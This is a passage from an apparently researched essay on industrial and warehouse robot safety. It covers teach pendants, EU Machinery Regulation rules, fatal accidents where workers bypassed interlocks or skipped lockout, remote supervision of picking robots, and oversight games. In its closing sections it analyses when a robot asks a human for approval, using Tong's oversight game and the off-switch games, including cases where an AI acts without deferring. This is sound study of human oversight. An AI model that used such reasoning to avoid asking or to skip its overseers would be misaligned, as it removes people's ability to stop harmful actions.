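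The arm also has to move slowly. It takes two seconds to cover half a metre at OSHA's limit of 250 millimetres per second, but only a quarter of a second at a working speed of two metres per second. Low speed helps most in open space, where the technician can step back. If letting go takes half a second, the arm travels another 125 millimetres before it starts to brake, which is too far if the technician's hand is 100 millimetres from a steel fixture.

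Single point of control disables the start button on the main panel while the technician has the pendant. ISO 10218-1, the part of the *Robotics* standard that covers the robot itself, lists single point of control among the robot's safety functions, along with the enabling function and speed-limit monitoring. All three should therefore keep working if the task software has a fault. OSHA's speed figure is guidance, so a designer should take the exact limit from the 2025 edition of the standard.

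### The European conditions for an open guard

The European Union's Machinery Regulation makes standstill the normal condition for repairs and puts adjustment points outside the danger zone. Where that is technically impossible, Annex III, section 1.2.5 sets four conditions for running a machine with a guard open or a protective device off. Selecting the special mode must bring all four into force at once:

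| Condition | What it prevents in a robot cell |
|---|---|
| All other control or operating modes are off | Someone at the main panel starts the automatic program |
| Hazardous functions work only through sustained-action controls | The arm keeps going after the technician falls or drops the pendant |
| Hazardous functions work only in reduced-risk conditions, without hazards from linked sequences | The arm moves at full speed, or its movement sets off a conveyor or another robot |
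| Nobody can set off a hazardous function by acting on the machine's sensors, deliberately or not | Cleaning a sensor makes the arm move, as at the Michigan press |

If a machine can't meet all four conditions at once, the mode selector must activate other protective measures that make the work area safe. The operator must also be able to control the moving parts from the place where they are adjusting them, so the Regulation allows a teach pendant inside the danger zone. The selector must be lockable in each position, so a technician who locks it and keeps the key can also prevent a return to automatic mode.

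None of the four conditions covers a second person in the cell. Suppose one technician holds the pendant while a colleague kneels on the far side of the arm to read a label. If the arm comes too close to the technician, the technician can stop it immediately. If it comes too close to the colleague, the technician has to notice before stopping it, and the colleague can only shout. If the colleague also had an enabling device, and the arm moved only while both people held theirs, either of them could stop it. But the second device would take up one of the colleague's hands, so people might leave it on its hook.

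### A pendant for one robot out of several

Michigan State University's *Case 404* describes a 57-year-old maintenance technician who died while carrying a pendant that controlled a different robot from the one that struck her. She worked on a welding line with three neighbouring cells. A robot in Cell 1 placed each part in Cell 2 for welding, and a robot in Cell 3 then took it out. Sliding doors between the cells went down to let the parts through.

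Cell 3's robot had a fault. The technician went in through that cell's gate, took the robot's pendant and apparently stepped over the lowered door into Cell 2. The gates of Cells 1 and 2 were still shut, so their interlocks did not detect her entry. Cell 1's robot then brought in a part and crushed her head against the metal fixture. The door program was supposed to prevent the robots from Cells 1 and 3 from being in Cell 2 together, but Cell 3's robot was already there.

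The worker could stop the robot she was repairing but not the one next to it, whose controls received no signal that she was there. The plant's procedure for Cell 2 was to open that cell's gate and put a lock on it, which would have left the robots on either side powered but inactive. The regulator cited the employer because nobody had used lockout. The details match the death of Wanda Holbrook at a car-parts plant in Ionia, Michigan. CBS News' *Company faces fine over worker's death by robot* reported a proposed fine of $7,000 over her death.

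### Personal locks that nobody used

In June 2016, a robot crushed a 20-year-old worker at Ajin, a car-parts plant in Alabama. The company had a written rule that would have protected her if followed. Everyone who entered a robot cell had to put the robots into manual mode, open the gate and hang a personal lock on it, even if other locks were already there. The locks held the gate open, which kept the robots off. In 2023, administrative law judge Gatto found in *Secretary of Labor v. Joon, LLC d/b/a Ajin USA* that little of this happened in practice.

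A security camera had filmed the hall for 71 minutes. Workers went in and out of the cells without placing a lock, and a supervisor working nearby stopped nobody. When a machine in one cell failed because of a sensor fault, a group that included two supervisors went in to look at it, also without locks. The young woman, Regina Elsea, followed about a minute later and was standing a foot and a half (about 45 centimetres) from her supervisor when the arm struck her.

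Two supervisors were already inside, so she had some reason to think the cell was safe. Anyone there could have protected the whole group by hanging a lock on the gate, and each may have assumed that someone else had. The sensor she was trying to clear was also out of reach from the front of the cell, where a light curtain would have detected her.

Managers knew that employees were skipping lockout. Internal emails from 2014, 2015 and May 2016 warned about it, and according to the first, some managers condoned it. An OSHA inspector who walked round the plant in March 2016 saw nobody skip lockout, but workers later testified that supervisors had told them OSHA was there.

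The company pleaded guilty to a wilful violation that caused a death. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case* reports a sentence of a $500,000 fine (the legal maximum), $1 million in restitution, and three years' probation with weekly lockout inspections. In the separate civil case, Gatto upheld most of the violations, and the U.S. Department of Labor (2023) put the penalties at more than $1.3 million. The company wanted a single penalty to cover several of the workers who had entered without locks. Gatto refused, reasoning that one employee's compliance would not ensure anyone else's.

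### Ways round the gate

Workers also lose their veto when they enter the robot's area without opening the gate. Posch describes the 1981 death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant. Unhooking the fence would have cut the robot's power, but Urada climbed over it and accidentally started the arm. In the United States in 1984, an operator who had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal instead of using the interlocked entrance, and the back end of the robot crushed him.

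Other workers open the gate but defeat its switch, for example by fixing a spare actuator into it so that the controls always register the gate as closed. The European Union requires guards that are not easy to bypass and that allow essential maintenance, if possible without removing the guard or disabling a protective device. The maintenance requirement probably prevents more bypassing, because a worker who can reach a dirty sensor from outside has no reason to go in.

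A control that only the exposed person can use also fails if the robot traps that person. Urada's colleagues did not know how to turn the robot off. At the Michigan press, the foreman was the only person on the shift who knew the code for moving the robot with the pendant, so his colleagues had to wait for someone from another shift. Rescuers need to be able to free a trapped person without relying on that person's key, code or memory.

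### The dispute over short jams

Employers object that full lockout takes too long for a small job. If lockout added five minutes to each jam that takes forty seconds to clear, ten jams would add fifty minutes, about a tenth of an eight-hour shift. People also skip slow procedures, so a quicker one that they use might protect them better. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Why Lockout/Tagout Violations Persist Despite Clear OSHA Standards* (2026), production pressure and complex systems undermine lockout even in workplaces that comply with the rules.

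The US rule makes some allowance for this. It exempts minor servicing during normal production if the work is routine, repetitive and integral to production, and if other measures, which might include an interlocked gate with a trapped key, protect the worker effectively. OSHA's *Letters of Interpretation* lists a letter on using a PLC, the industrial computer that runs a machine, as the protective measure for minor servicing. Another OSHA list includes letters on ANSI/ASSE Z244.1, a voluntary US standard for lockout and alternative methods, and on inch-safe-service, a technique printers use to move a press a little at a time and make it safe before they touch it.

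The employer in the Argent case relied on the minor-servicing exemption. Sticky material went crooked in its press every day, and operators straightened it by hand. The company provided blocks to hold up the roller bar, but the injured operator had not used them. An administrative law judge accepted that the work was routine and repetitive. The state's appeal board reversed that decision, and the Michigan Court of Appeals agreed with the board in March 2026. The court held that the adjustments were routine but not repetitive, because nobody could predict when the material would go crooked. That ruled out the exemption, so the court did not need to consider how well the blocks would have protected the operator.

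Jams in a robot cell are unpredictable in the same way. Under the court's reading, few would qualify for the exemption, even in a cell with an excellent trapped-key system. The opinion is unpublished and concerns a press, so courts elsewhere may decide differently. I expect employers to keep contesting the point, because under this reading a good alternative doesn't help them qualify.

The rule covers only "unexpected" start-up. Gatto cites an earlier decision under which a start is unexpected if no mechanism gives adequate advance notice of it. An employer could therefore also argue that a cell with a siren and a delay falls outside the rule, in which case the worker would have a warning instead of a veto.

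The Ajin case weakens the argument that people skip lockout because it is slow. Hanging a padlock on a gate takes seconds, and the supervisors skipped it too. But employers have a point that the procedure should suit the machine, and the rule lets a worker service a plug-in machine without lockout if unplugging it removes the danger and the worker alone controls the plug.

The same test would apply to a short jam in the parcel cell. The operator could use a trapped key instead of locking every switch if the key keeps the arm and conveyor stopped, nothing can fall when the jam comes free, and only the operator has the key. The gate should also stay locked until the operator takes the key, so that skipping the procedure is harder than following it. For the hose replacement, the technician would still need to lock off the power and the air.

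## Approving picks from a remote desk

The task software cannot choose a grasp for the two overlapping grey bags, so a remote supervisor has to point to one. Nobody has to enter the parcel cell, the gate is shut, and the arm can move. The supervisor is an approver because the arm stays still until they answer, but they have much less information about the cell than the operator at the gate or the technician with the pendant.

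Plus One Robotics, a US company, sells vision software for parcel-picking arms and a remote service called Yonder. It calls the service's supervisors crew chiefs. The company has published a lot about how the service works, including some unflattering numbers. Nearly all the figures come from the company, which has an interest in showing that remote help is quick and cheap.

### From a failed grasp to the next pick

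*Robots Work, People Rule*, by Plus One Robotics engineers Suay, Majumdar and Grollman, describes what happens after a failed pick. Some details below come from Robotics 24/7's interview with chief executive Erik Nieves and from the company's *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*, a supervisor's account.

1. A camera takes a picture of the picking area, and the task software looks for a parcel to pick.
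2. If the software's confidence is below a set threshold, or a pick has just failed, it sends a request with the picture to the remote desk.
3. The supervisor hears a beep and sees the same image that the software used.
4. The supervisor clicks on the parcel to pick next. If the container has nothing in it, the supervisor clicks "Empty" and the robot moves on to the next one.
5. The arm picks the chosen parcel, and the system stores the picture and the answer as training data.

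*Enhancing Robotic Unstructured Bin-Picking Performance by Enabling Remote Human Interventions*, by Kaipa, Kankanhalli-Nagendra and colleagues, describes a similar robot. It rated how well it had recognised a part in a bin and called a remote operator when the rating was too low.

Plus One Robotics has published differing timings. *Our Bet on Human-in-the-Loop Automation* gives a response time of 2 to 5 seconds, with the robot standing still for 5 to 10. *From Human-in-the-Loop to AI-in-the-Loop* gives an average of about ten seconds for the whole exchange. The picture takes four seconds to travel from the cell to the cloud, and the supervisor takes the other six to choose a parcel and outline it.

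Even ten seconds is much faster than walking to the cell, which can take minutes in a large warehouse. The company estimates that 300,000 visits by local staff cost $15 million, or $50 each, while a remote answer costs $2.50. But it also estimates that 3.8 million remote answers saved customers nearly $5 million, or about $1.30 per answer, which is hard to reconcile with the $47.50 difference in cost between a visit and a remote answer.

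Remote answers also improve safety by keeping people out of the cell. Plus One Robotics reports that its supervisors can correct more than 98% of problems remotely. They stepped in on 3.8 million of 250 million picks by 60 robots, about 1.5%. If those were 98% of all the problems, local staff had to handle roughly 78,000 others. For some of these, a person would have had to enter the cell, and then someone had to check that everyone was out before restarting the robot.

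### What reaches the desk

*Robots work. People rule*, by Plus One Robotics, describes a supervisor who has a still picture on one monitor and a live view of a robot arm in a customer's warehouse on another. These views are enough to tell two bags apart, and they can also reveal slow changes that a passing worker might miss. The company says a supervisor will often recognise a torn suction cup before the local staff do, and can contact the maintenance team.

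Much of what a person beside the cell would notice does not reach the desk:

| | What the supervisor may see | What the supervisor lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The rest of the cell | The part within the camera's view | The floor behind a cabinet, the far end of the conveyor |
| People nearby | Anyone in view when the camera took the picture | Anyone out of view or who arrived later |
| Weight | The parcel's size, perhaps a label | The actual weight, or a load that shifts inside the box |
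| Damage | A torn corner, spilled contents | A wet underside, a smell, broken glass inside |
| Sound | Nothing, unless the cell has a microphone | A shout, a hissing suction cup, a grinding joint |

A designer could send some of this information. Plus One Robotics mentions audio as one kind of data that a remote person might receive. Brightpick, which makes mobile picking robots, puts touch sensors in the gripper. According to its *How Reliable Is Robotic Picking in Real Warehouse Operations?*, these sensors detect when the grip on an item is too loose, which a camera alone might miss. A display could show the supervisor that reading. But more cameras and readings take longer to check. Plus One Robotics also advertises in *Yonder* that supervisors can use the service on a phone, where a person at the edge of the picture would be easy to miss.

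The picture is also old by the time the arm moves. If the supervisor's answer arrives ten seconds after the camera takes the picture, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second could have covered 14 metres, so a picture of an empty cell doesn't show that the cell is still empty. The parcels may have moved too, so the software should take a new picture before acting and check that the chosen parcel is still where the supervisor marked it.

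### Choosing a parcel and approving a hazard

For most picks, even a bad choice by the remote supervisor puts no one in more danger than the previous pick did, provided that every safety function is still active. The arm was already in automatic mode behind a closed gate and had been picking parcels for hours without approval. The supervisor's click selects one of the parcels the arm could have picked anyway, at the same speed and within the same limits. A bad choice may cause the arm to drop a parcel or put two on the conveyor at once.

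The supervisor choosing between two grey bags needs to know which one is on top. A manual reset is different because it removes a protection, so the person pressing the button needs to know where everyone is.

Some remote commands go further than choosing a parcel. Plus One Robotics' *10 Patents That Power Human–Robot Collaboration* describes an override mode for a parcel that has slid outside the robot's mapped work area. The map keeps the arm from hitting racking, conveyor belts and other equipment. In override mode, the supervisor can judge it safe for the arm to leave the area briefly and fetch the parcel.

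The supervisor is then approving a hazard. The company describes the danger as damage to equipment, but the same boundary may also keep the arm away from people. Suppose the mapped area ends 40 centimetres from the fence, and the supervisor sends the arm 20 centimetres past its edge to pick up a parcel that sticks out 30 centimetres beyond the gripper. The parcel would hit the fence, and the picture of the parcel would probably not show anyone leaning on the other side.

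The override can be reasonable if it relaxes only an equipment-protection limit in the task software, and the safety control system enforces a separate, wider limit that the supervisor cannot change. This is consistent with Annex III, section 1.2.1 of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment and forbids operators to change settings or rules where this could lead to a hazardous situation.

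Another of the patented functions, Check One, pauses the robot when a package looks unstable, misaligned or badly labelled and waits for a person to confirm the pick. Confirming a pick can mean approving a hazard, depending on the parcel. A crooked label only causes a sorting problem, but a leaking drum of cleaning fluid could injure the worker who takes it off the conveyor outside the fence, and a light curtain would not prevent that. The supervisor needs a way to refuse the pick and call someone on site, and staff need to know not to put the drum back in the container.

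The company also separated choosing from watching for danger when it tried to automate the desk. It divides the supervisor's work into outlining the parcels, deciding which to pick next, and noticing unexpected faults such as a spilled package or a torn belt. With Google DeepMind and the consultancy 66degrees, it built a cloud system to do the first two jobs. One model outlined the objects in a picture, and Google's Gemini chose among them. The developers had 6,000 examples of human answers to work from.

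The system chose the same parcel as the human supervisor in fewer than 30% of cases, but several parcels may be good choices, and expert supervisors rated 80% of its selections acceptable. Human supervisors succeed on the first attempt more than 95% of the time. Although the 80% figure measures expert opinion rather than actual picks, Plus One Robotics considered the gap too large to let the system act alone. The company is exploring whether the system could propose outlines for supervisors to check.

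A better model may well close that gap, but it would not replace the person who notices the torn belt, because the company left that job for later. Even if the model chose every parcel correctly, an operator that used it to select grasps would need another way to detect such faults.

### Protection inside the cell

The supervisor may not know whether anyone is nearby, so the cell has to protect people whatever the supervisor commands. The click should go to the task software, which plans a movement, while the safety control system separately determines whether the motors may run. If the gate is open, the click has no effect. If someone breaks a light curtain while the arm is reaching for the bag, the arm stops, and the supervisor cannot clear that stop. The manual reset stays at the gate, where a person can look inside the cell.

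A remote stop button is too slow to replace these safeguards. Nieves told Robotics 24/7 that the company's arms have to make at least 25 picks a minute, or one every 2.4 seconds. If a picture takes four seconds to reach the desk, the arm can finish one pick and be well into the next before the supervisor sees that someone has come too close. A live video feed might be faster, but the supervisor would still have to be watching the right robot out of twenty.

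The command that sends a stalled arm back to its home position also needs this protection. It restarts the arm, perhaps from an awkward position, when someone on site may think the arm is switched off. If the desk counts as a control position, the Regulation also requires a view of the danger zones or a start block, and a camera aimed at the parcels does not provide that view. The start therefore has to depend on the gate, the light curtains and, where someone could be inside with the gate shut, presence sensors.

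The German occupational safety commission KAN takes a similar position on driverless farm machines. Its *Safety of highly automated, driverless mobile agricultural machinery* (2025) calls for reliable detection of people, including children, and for tests with dummies that stand, kneel and lie down. It considers current assistance systems, which help a driver notice people, inadequate for this. The demand about children matters less in most warehouses because, unlike fields, they are closed to the public. The objection to assistance systems still applies, because a camera feed to a remote desk also relies on a person's attention. The demand for tests in different postures applies too, since a technician behind a robot is often kneeling.

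### How many robots one person can handle

Plus One Robotics has a supervisor who can control 20 or more robots at once, while Plus One Robotics' *Full Circle, from Order-Filling to Filling POs* gives 10 or more. Whether either number is realistic depends on how often the robots send requests and how long an answer takes:

share of the supervisor's time = robots × picks per hour × exception rate × seconds per answer ÷ 3,600

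Twenty robots each making 600 picks an hour make 12,000 picks an hour in total. If 2% become exceptions, the supervisor gets 240 requests an hour. At four seconds each, they take 960 seconds, or about 27% of the hour. The table also gives the load at the six seconds that Plus One measured, and the estimated time the robots would have to wait.

| Exception rate | Requests per hour | Load at 4 seconds | Load at 6 seconds | Average wait in the queue, 4-second answers | Robots stopped at any moment, 4-second answers |
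|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 240 | 27% | 40% | 1.3 seconds | 0.3 |
| 5% | 600 | 67% | 100% | 5 seconds | 1.4 |
| 8% | 960 | 107% | 160% | 13 seconds | 3.6 |

The last two columns come from a standard queueing model in which requests arrive at random, answer times vary widely around four seconds, and a stopped robot sends no further requests. The model leaves out the time the picture takes to reach the supervisor. Including it would increase the number of stopped robots without adding to the supervisor's work.

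A queue forms well before the supervisor runs out of time. At a 5% exception rate, the supervisor has a third of the hour free, but requests bunch together, and a robot waits longer on average for its turn than for the answer. At 8%, the requests would take more than the whole hour. The queue stays limited because waiting robots make no picks and so cause no exceptions, but three or four of the twenty are always standing still, and the site loses about 18% of its output.

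At this pace, Plus One's average exception rate of 1.5% would be manageable, taking about 20% of the supervisor's time if each answer took four seconds and 30% if each took six. But at 25 picks a minute, twenty robots with the same exception rate would take up 76% of the supervisor's time with six-second answers.

New installations can need human help much more often. In an early deployment that Suay and colleagues describe, about 23,000 of 36,000 picks (64%) needed a person. At that rate, three robots making 600 picks an hour each would overload one supervisor, even if each answer took only four seconds. This system made only about 2,400 picks a week, so the load was light. The engineers then retrained the vision model on the supervisors' answers, and its score for finding the new parcels rose from 0.58 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect.

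The request rate can also rise well above its average on some days. Nieves expects a fully trained system to work for about two days before some item arrives in new packaging. If a retailer changes its wrapping for the holidays, every robot that handles the wrapping may start sending requests on the same morning. A site that plans for a 2% request rate could then have 8% for several hours, so it needs a second supervisor on call or some way to set difficult parcels aside.

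A heavy load also leaves the supervisor no time to look around. At a 5% exception rate, if the supervisor spent an extra five seconds on each request checking the live view for people, each hour's 600 requests would take an hour and a half to handle. The Regulation directs designers to avoid a work rate set by the machine, and a queue of stopped robots sets such a rate.

### What the robot does while it waits

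Plus One Robotics' *Robots “Over There”* points out that remote help suits jobs where the robot can pause, but not real-time control of a car at 85 miles per hour. A picking arm can pause, but where and how it pauses matters. Plus One Robotics says the robot can halt, hover over its target, or abandon the attempt and start again.

Hovering saves a second or two when the answer comes, but if the gripper is holding a parcel, a weak seal may give way during a long wait. It is usually better to put the parcel down and wait with an empty gripper, away from the opening where people load containers. The cell should also have a light to show that the robot is waiting for a remote answer, since someone in another city can set it moving with a click.

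If the supervisor doesn't answer, the software needs a fallback, such as picking a different parcel or sending the container to a person on site. It should not act on its own best guess, because it sent the request when its confidence in that guess was too low. Plus One already handles one kind of fault without the remote desk. When an arm picks up two parcels by mistake, the conveyor can run backwards and drop them into a reject bin, where an employee sorts them out while the arm keeps working.

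Sending requests early can also shorten the wait. A patent published by USPTO.report describes a queue that orders requests by when the robot will need each answer. A supervisor could then choose a grasp while the arm is handling other objects. But the answers are older by the time the robot uses them, so the final check with a new picture becomes more important.

A network connection can be more dangerous when it recovers than when it fails. Suppose the supervisor clicks on a bag just as the network drops. A minute later, the operator on site goes in, moves the bags, comes out and restarts the cell. The network then recovers and delivers the old click. To keep the arm from acting on it, each request should have its own number and an expiry time, and opening the gate should cancel any request still waiting.

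Under Annex III, section 1.2.6 of the Regulation, neither losing nor regaining the connection may lead to a hazardous situation. The machine must not start unexpectedly or drop what it is holding, a stop command already given must still take effect, and the protective devices must keep working or stop the machine. A fixed arm that meets these conditions can keep making the picks it can resolve alone. It needs the remote desk to keep production going, but its safety control system should work without the desk.

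### Brightpick's mobile robots

Brightpick's robots drive through the warehouse and pick items from storage containers called totes. Brightpick reports that a small model on the robot succeeds on the first attempt more than 98% of the time. If it fails, a larger model on a server in the building tries again, which raises the reported success rate above 99.7%. A person gets the task only if both fail. At that rate, twenty robots each making 600 picks an hour would send fewer than 36 requests an hour. This estimate is based on failed picks, so it may leave out other reasons for calling a person.

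The fleet software can then either have a remote operator guide the robot through the pick or send the robot with the tote to a workstation, where someone picks the item by hand. The person at the workstation can feel the weight and notice a wet box, so the robot's mobility solves part of the information problem that a fixed cell has. The trip to the workstation takes longer, but the rest of the fleet can keep working.

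Protecting people is also harder when the robot is mobile, because the danger zone moves with it into aisles where people may be working. The European Union has therefore written separate rules for supervising such machines remotely.

### The European rule on remote supervision

The rules cover autonomous mobile machinery, meaning mobile machines with a mode in which all the essential safety functions work throughout the travel and working area without an operator's constant involvement. They do not cover a robot arm bolted to the floor, even if the same person supervises both from the same desk. Most of the Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and machines placed on the market earlier fall under the 2006 Directive (Baker McKenzie, 2025).

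Section 3.2.4 of Annex III defines what the remote desk, which it calls the supervisory function, may do and what information it must supply:

- The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state.
- These actions must be possible only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices work.
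- The information must give the supervisor a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning.
- It must alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention.
- If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

Section 3.3 adds that the machine's control system must perform the safety functions even when the supervisor orders an action. The machine must also work in an enclosed zone, detect nearby people and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. The supervisor's view is therefore an extra protection. If the supervisor misses a person in the aisle and orders a start, the robot should still not drive into them.

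Read literally, the second condition applies to all the permitted actions, including stopping, so a supervisor whose camera failed would also lose the stop button. That can hardly be the intention, and section 1.2.1 requires that nothing impede manual stopping. A sensible design would block remote starts when the view is lost but keep the stop available.

Remotely guided picking is harder to classify, because guiding a gripper into a tote is not a start, a stop or a move to safety. A maker could treat it as a separate remote-control mode. If the operator's commands also drive the machine, the rules for remote-controlled machinery require it to stop automatically when the operator loses control or when no validation signal arrives within a set time. If the base stays parked and only the arm moves, it is less clear which rules apply.

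Whether one person can supervise many robots depends on what counts as a view. The word "indirectly" in the rule allows cameras, but nobody can watch twenty feeds at once. A supervisor who looks at each feed for one second needs twenty seconds to check them all, and in that time a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 30 metres. If the rule required constant watching, one supervisor could hardly manage two robots in different aisles.

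The wording supports a looser reading, in which the supervisor can rely on alerts most of the time and look closely before ordering a movement. The European Union defines the supervisory function as "remote non permanent surveillance", and the information only has to enable a complete view. Under section 1.1.6, designers are also to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration.

One person could then supervise twenty robots if close checks were rare. Suppose each robot needs a remote restart twice an hour, and the supervisor spends 45 seconds checking around it through the cameras each time. Those checks would fill half of every hour. Answering grasp requests as well would take up 77% of the supervisor's time in total at a 2% exception rate, and 117% at a 5% rate. A robot must be able to wait safely for a restart, so it should not stop across an emergency exit.

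"Active" could also mean either that the connection works and someone can receive alerts, or only that the system is switched on. Brightpick's *How to achieve lights-out warehousing* describes robots that keep picking while the building is empty and save any exception that needs physical help until the team returns. Under the first reading, these robots would have to stop if nobody was on duty to receive an alert.

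Section 3.2.4 begins with "where relevant", but the Regulation doesn't explain when a supervisory function is relevant, and the sentence that forbids operation without one has no exception of its own. A maker might still argue that its machine doesn't need the function. The European farm machinery association CEMA leans toward that view in *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, which describes the supervisor as a possibility.

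The European Commission's guide could settle this, but its editors have taken up other subjects first. In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) listed autonomous mobile machinery after overhead power lines. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission published four chapters in November, including the one on power lines, but the explanation of autonomous mobile machines was still unfinished. Even the finished guide will not be legally binding. Until it appears, a cautious maker would stop the robots whenever nobody is on duty to receive their alerts.

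## When the software knows of a danger the approver cannot see

A remote supervisor may miss a hazard because no camera covers it. In other cases the robot's sensors detect the hazard but the robot goes ahead anyway, because the task software sends no request or the approver mistakes the request for a routine one. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models this as a game, a mathematical description of two parties whose choices together determine the result.

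### The bent shelf bracket

A floor operator with no background in robotics supervises a warehouse. A mobile robot proposes to fetch an item from a top shelf at high speed. Its depth cameras and force sensors detect that a bracket under the shelf has partly collapsed, so a fast grasp would shift the load and topple the stack into the aisle. The operator can't see the bracket from the floor.

She has information that the robot lacks, namely how much she minds a toppled stack compared with a slow pick. Tong gives her a value for each of five outcomes, in arbitrary points, and gives the chance of each outcome with a damaged and a sound shelf:

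| Outcome | Value to the operator | Chance if the shelf is damaged | Chance if the shelf is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples and blocks the aisle | −1,000 | 70% | 0% |
| Robot drops the item, minor spill | −700 | 20% | 0% |
| Normal pick, some instability later | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| Pick 30% faster, no incident | +500 | 0% | 80% |
| Faster pick, slight misalignment | +200 | 0% | 15% |

With a damaged shelf, the retrieval is worth 0.70 × (−1,000) + 0.20 × (−700) = −840 points on average. With a sound shelf, it is worth 0.80 × 500 + 0.15 × 200 = +430.

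The robot can "play" (carry out the retrieval at once) or "ask". The operator can "trust" the proposal or "oversee" it, which here means stopping the robot, for a score of 0. She can stop it only if it asks. Asking carries a 100-point penalty for the interruption, and overseeing adds no further penalty. Both receive the same score, so the robot gains nothing by misleading her.

### Why the operator lets the stack fall

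Before any request, the operator puts the chance of a hazard at 0.30. She therefore expects the retrieval to be worth 0.70 × 430 + 0.30 × (−840) = 301 − 252 = +49 points. Stopping it would give her 0, so she trusts the robot.

She would change her mind once the expected loss exceeded the expected gain. If q is her estimate of the chance of a hazard, the two are equal when q × 840 = (1 − q) × 430, which gives q = 430 ÷ 1,270, or about 0.34. Her estimate is 0.30, which is slightly too low to change her mind.

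The robot has detected the bracket but has no data on the operator's priorities. Tong allows for a second kind of operator, who values speed so highly that she would want the retrieval even from a damaged shelf. The robot gives each kind a 50% chance. Asking loses 100 points with either kind, but saves 840 if the operator is cautious and stops the retrieval. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a cautious operator is above 100 ÷ 840, or about 0.12. At 50%, each request about a damaged shelf gains 420 − 100 = 320 points on average. Shelves are damaged 30% of the time, so the average gain per proposed retrieval is 96 points.

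The 0.12 figure doesn't depend on how common hazards are, because the robot would ask only after detecting one. But it holds only if a cautious operator will stop the retrieval when asked. If she is going to approve it anyway, asking loses 100 points and changes nothing, so a robot that shares her goals and predicts her answer doesn't ask. It makes the grasp, and the stack falls. Neither party has miscalculated, and the same thing happens whenever the chance of a cautious operator is above 0.12 and her estimate of the hazard is 0.34 or less.

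### Requests that count as evidence

The failure disappears if both parties know beforehand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard. A request then raises the operator's estimate of the probability of a hazard from 0.30 to 1. The retrieval is now worth −840 to her, so she stops it, whatever her estimate was before.

Suppose instead that she thinks the robot asks before every top-shelf retrieval, or whenever its software can't tell two boxes apart. The same message then leaves her estimate at 0.30, and she approves.

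The remote supervisor in the parcel cell may answer 240 requests an hour about overlapping bags, and has good reason to assume that the next one is about bags too. A request about danger therefore needs a signal that the software never uses for ordinary exceptions. The request should also include the reason for it. Tong's robot can send only the request itself, but a real robot could attach its picture of the bracket. The operator could then judge the evidence herself, even if she didn't know how often the robot's warnings were right.

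Tong's robot also has no way to drop its own proposal, which a real robot should have. It can only act or ask. A person has to approve a dangerous movement, but a robot that has detected a collapsing shelf could hold still, or fetch the item slowly, without anyone's permission. If the software is certain of the hazard, dropping the dangerous movement protects people better than any request for approval. If the software is often wrong, the robot will spend a lot of time standing still, and the operator will want some way to make it continue.

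### How many false alarms a request can survive

Tong's robot is never wrong about the bracket. A real detector will sometimes send a request about a sound shelf, and each false alarm weakens the evidence in the next request. The effect follows from Bayes' rule:

odds of a hazard after a request = odds before it × (share of hazardous actions that trigger a request ÷ share of safe actions that trigger one)

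With Tong's payoffs, the operator stops the robot only if the odds of danger after the request are above 430 ÷ 840, or about 0.51. In the shelf example, the odds start at 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43, which is already close. The robot could request approval for about 80% of its safe retrievals, and she would still be right to stop it every time it asked.

Most warehouse hazards are much rarer than that. If one action in 1,000 is hazardous, the odds start at 1 to 999. Even if the robot detects every hazard, the odds after a request exceed 0.51 only if it sends requests about fewer than 0.2% of safe actions. Twenty robots making 600 picks an hour each would produce these figures:

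| Share of safe actions that trigger a request | Real hazards per hour | False alarms per hour | Chance that a request is about a real hazard | Better choice for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12 | 12 | 50% | Stop |
| 0.2% | 12 | 24 | 33% | Go ahead, by a hair |
| 1% | 12 | 120 | 9% | Go ahead |
| 5% | 12 | 599 | 2% | Go ahead |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an operator who makes every calculation correctly will approve all twelve hazardous actions. Training her to pay more attention would not help, because the requests do not contain enough evidence to justify stopping.

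The false-alarm rate actually has to be a little below 0.2%, because at 0.2% the good picks she stops cancel out the accidents she prevents, leaving no benefit to offset the interruptions. With Tong's penalty of 100 points per request, asking is worthwhile only if the rate is below about 0.14%. Missed hazards lower the limit further, so a detector that catches half of them must also produce half as many false alarms.

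More severe harm can justify stopping even when the robot sends more requests about safe actions. If a falling stack could injure someone and the operator counted a hazardous retrieval as −84,000 instead of −840, she would be right to stop even if the robot sent requests about nearly 20% of safe actions. But she would also stop nearly a fifth of her safe picks, which few warehouses would tolerate for long.

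Giving the operator an option that loses fewer points than stopping would help more. Suppose she could look at the shelf through another camera, or have someone inspect it while the robot stands still, at a loss of 50 points. Checking is better than going ahead once the chance of a hazard is above 50 ÷ 840, or about 6%. The robot can then send requests for about 1.6% of safe actions, eight times as many as before, and she will still have reason to act on each one.

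### The off-switch games

Tong's model builds on *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), in which the human knows everything that matters. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The robot tries to maximise the human's satisfaction but is unsure what would satisfy them.

Under these conditions, the robot never does worse by waiting, because the person allows every good action and stops every bad one. With Tong's figures, an operator who could see the bracket would allow the 70% of retrievals that are safe and stop the others, for an average of 0.70 × 430 = 301 points. A robot that acted without waiting would average 49 points.

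The argument for having a robot wait for a person's decision depends on the person choosing well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within the child's reach. The more uncertain the robot is about what the person wants, the more mistakes the person can make before waiting is no longer worthwhile.

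Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the person has all the facts. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

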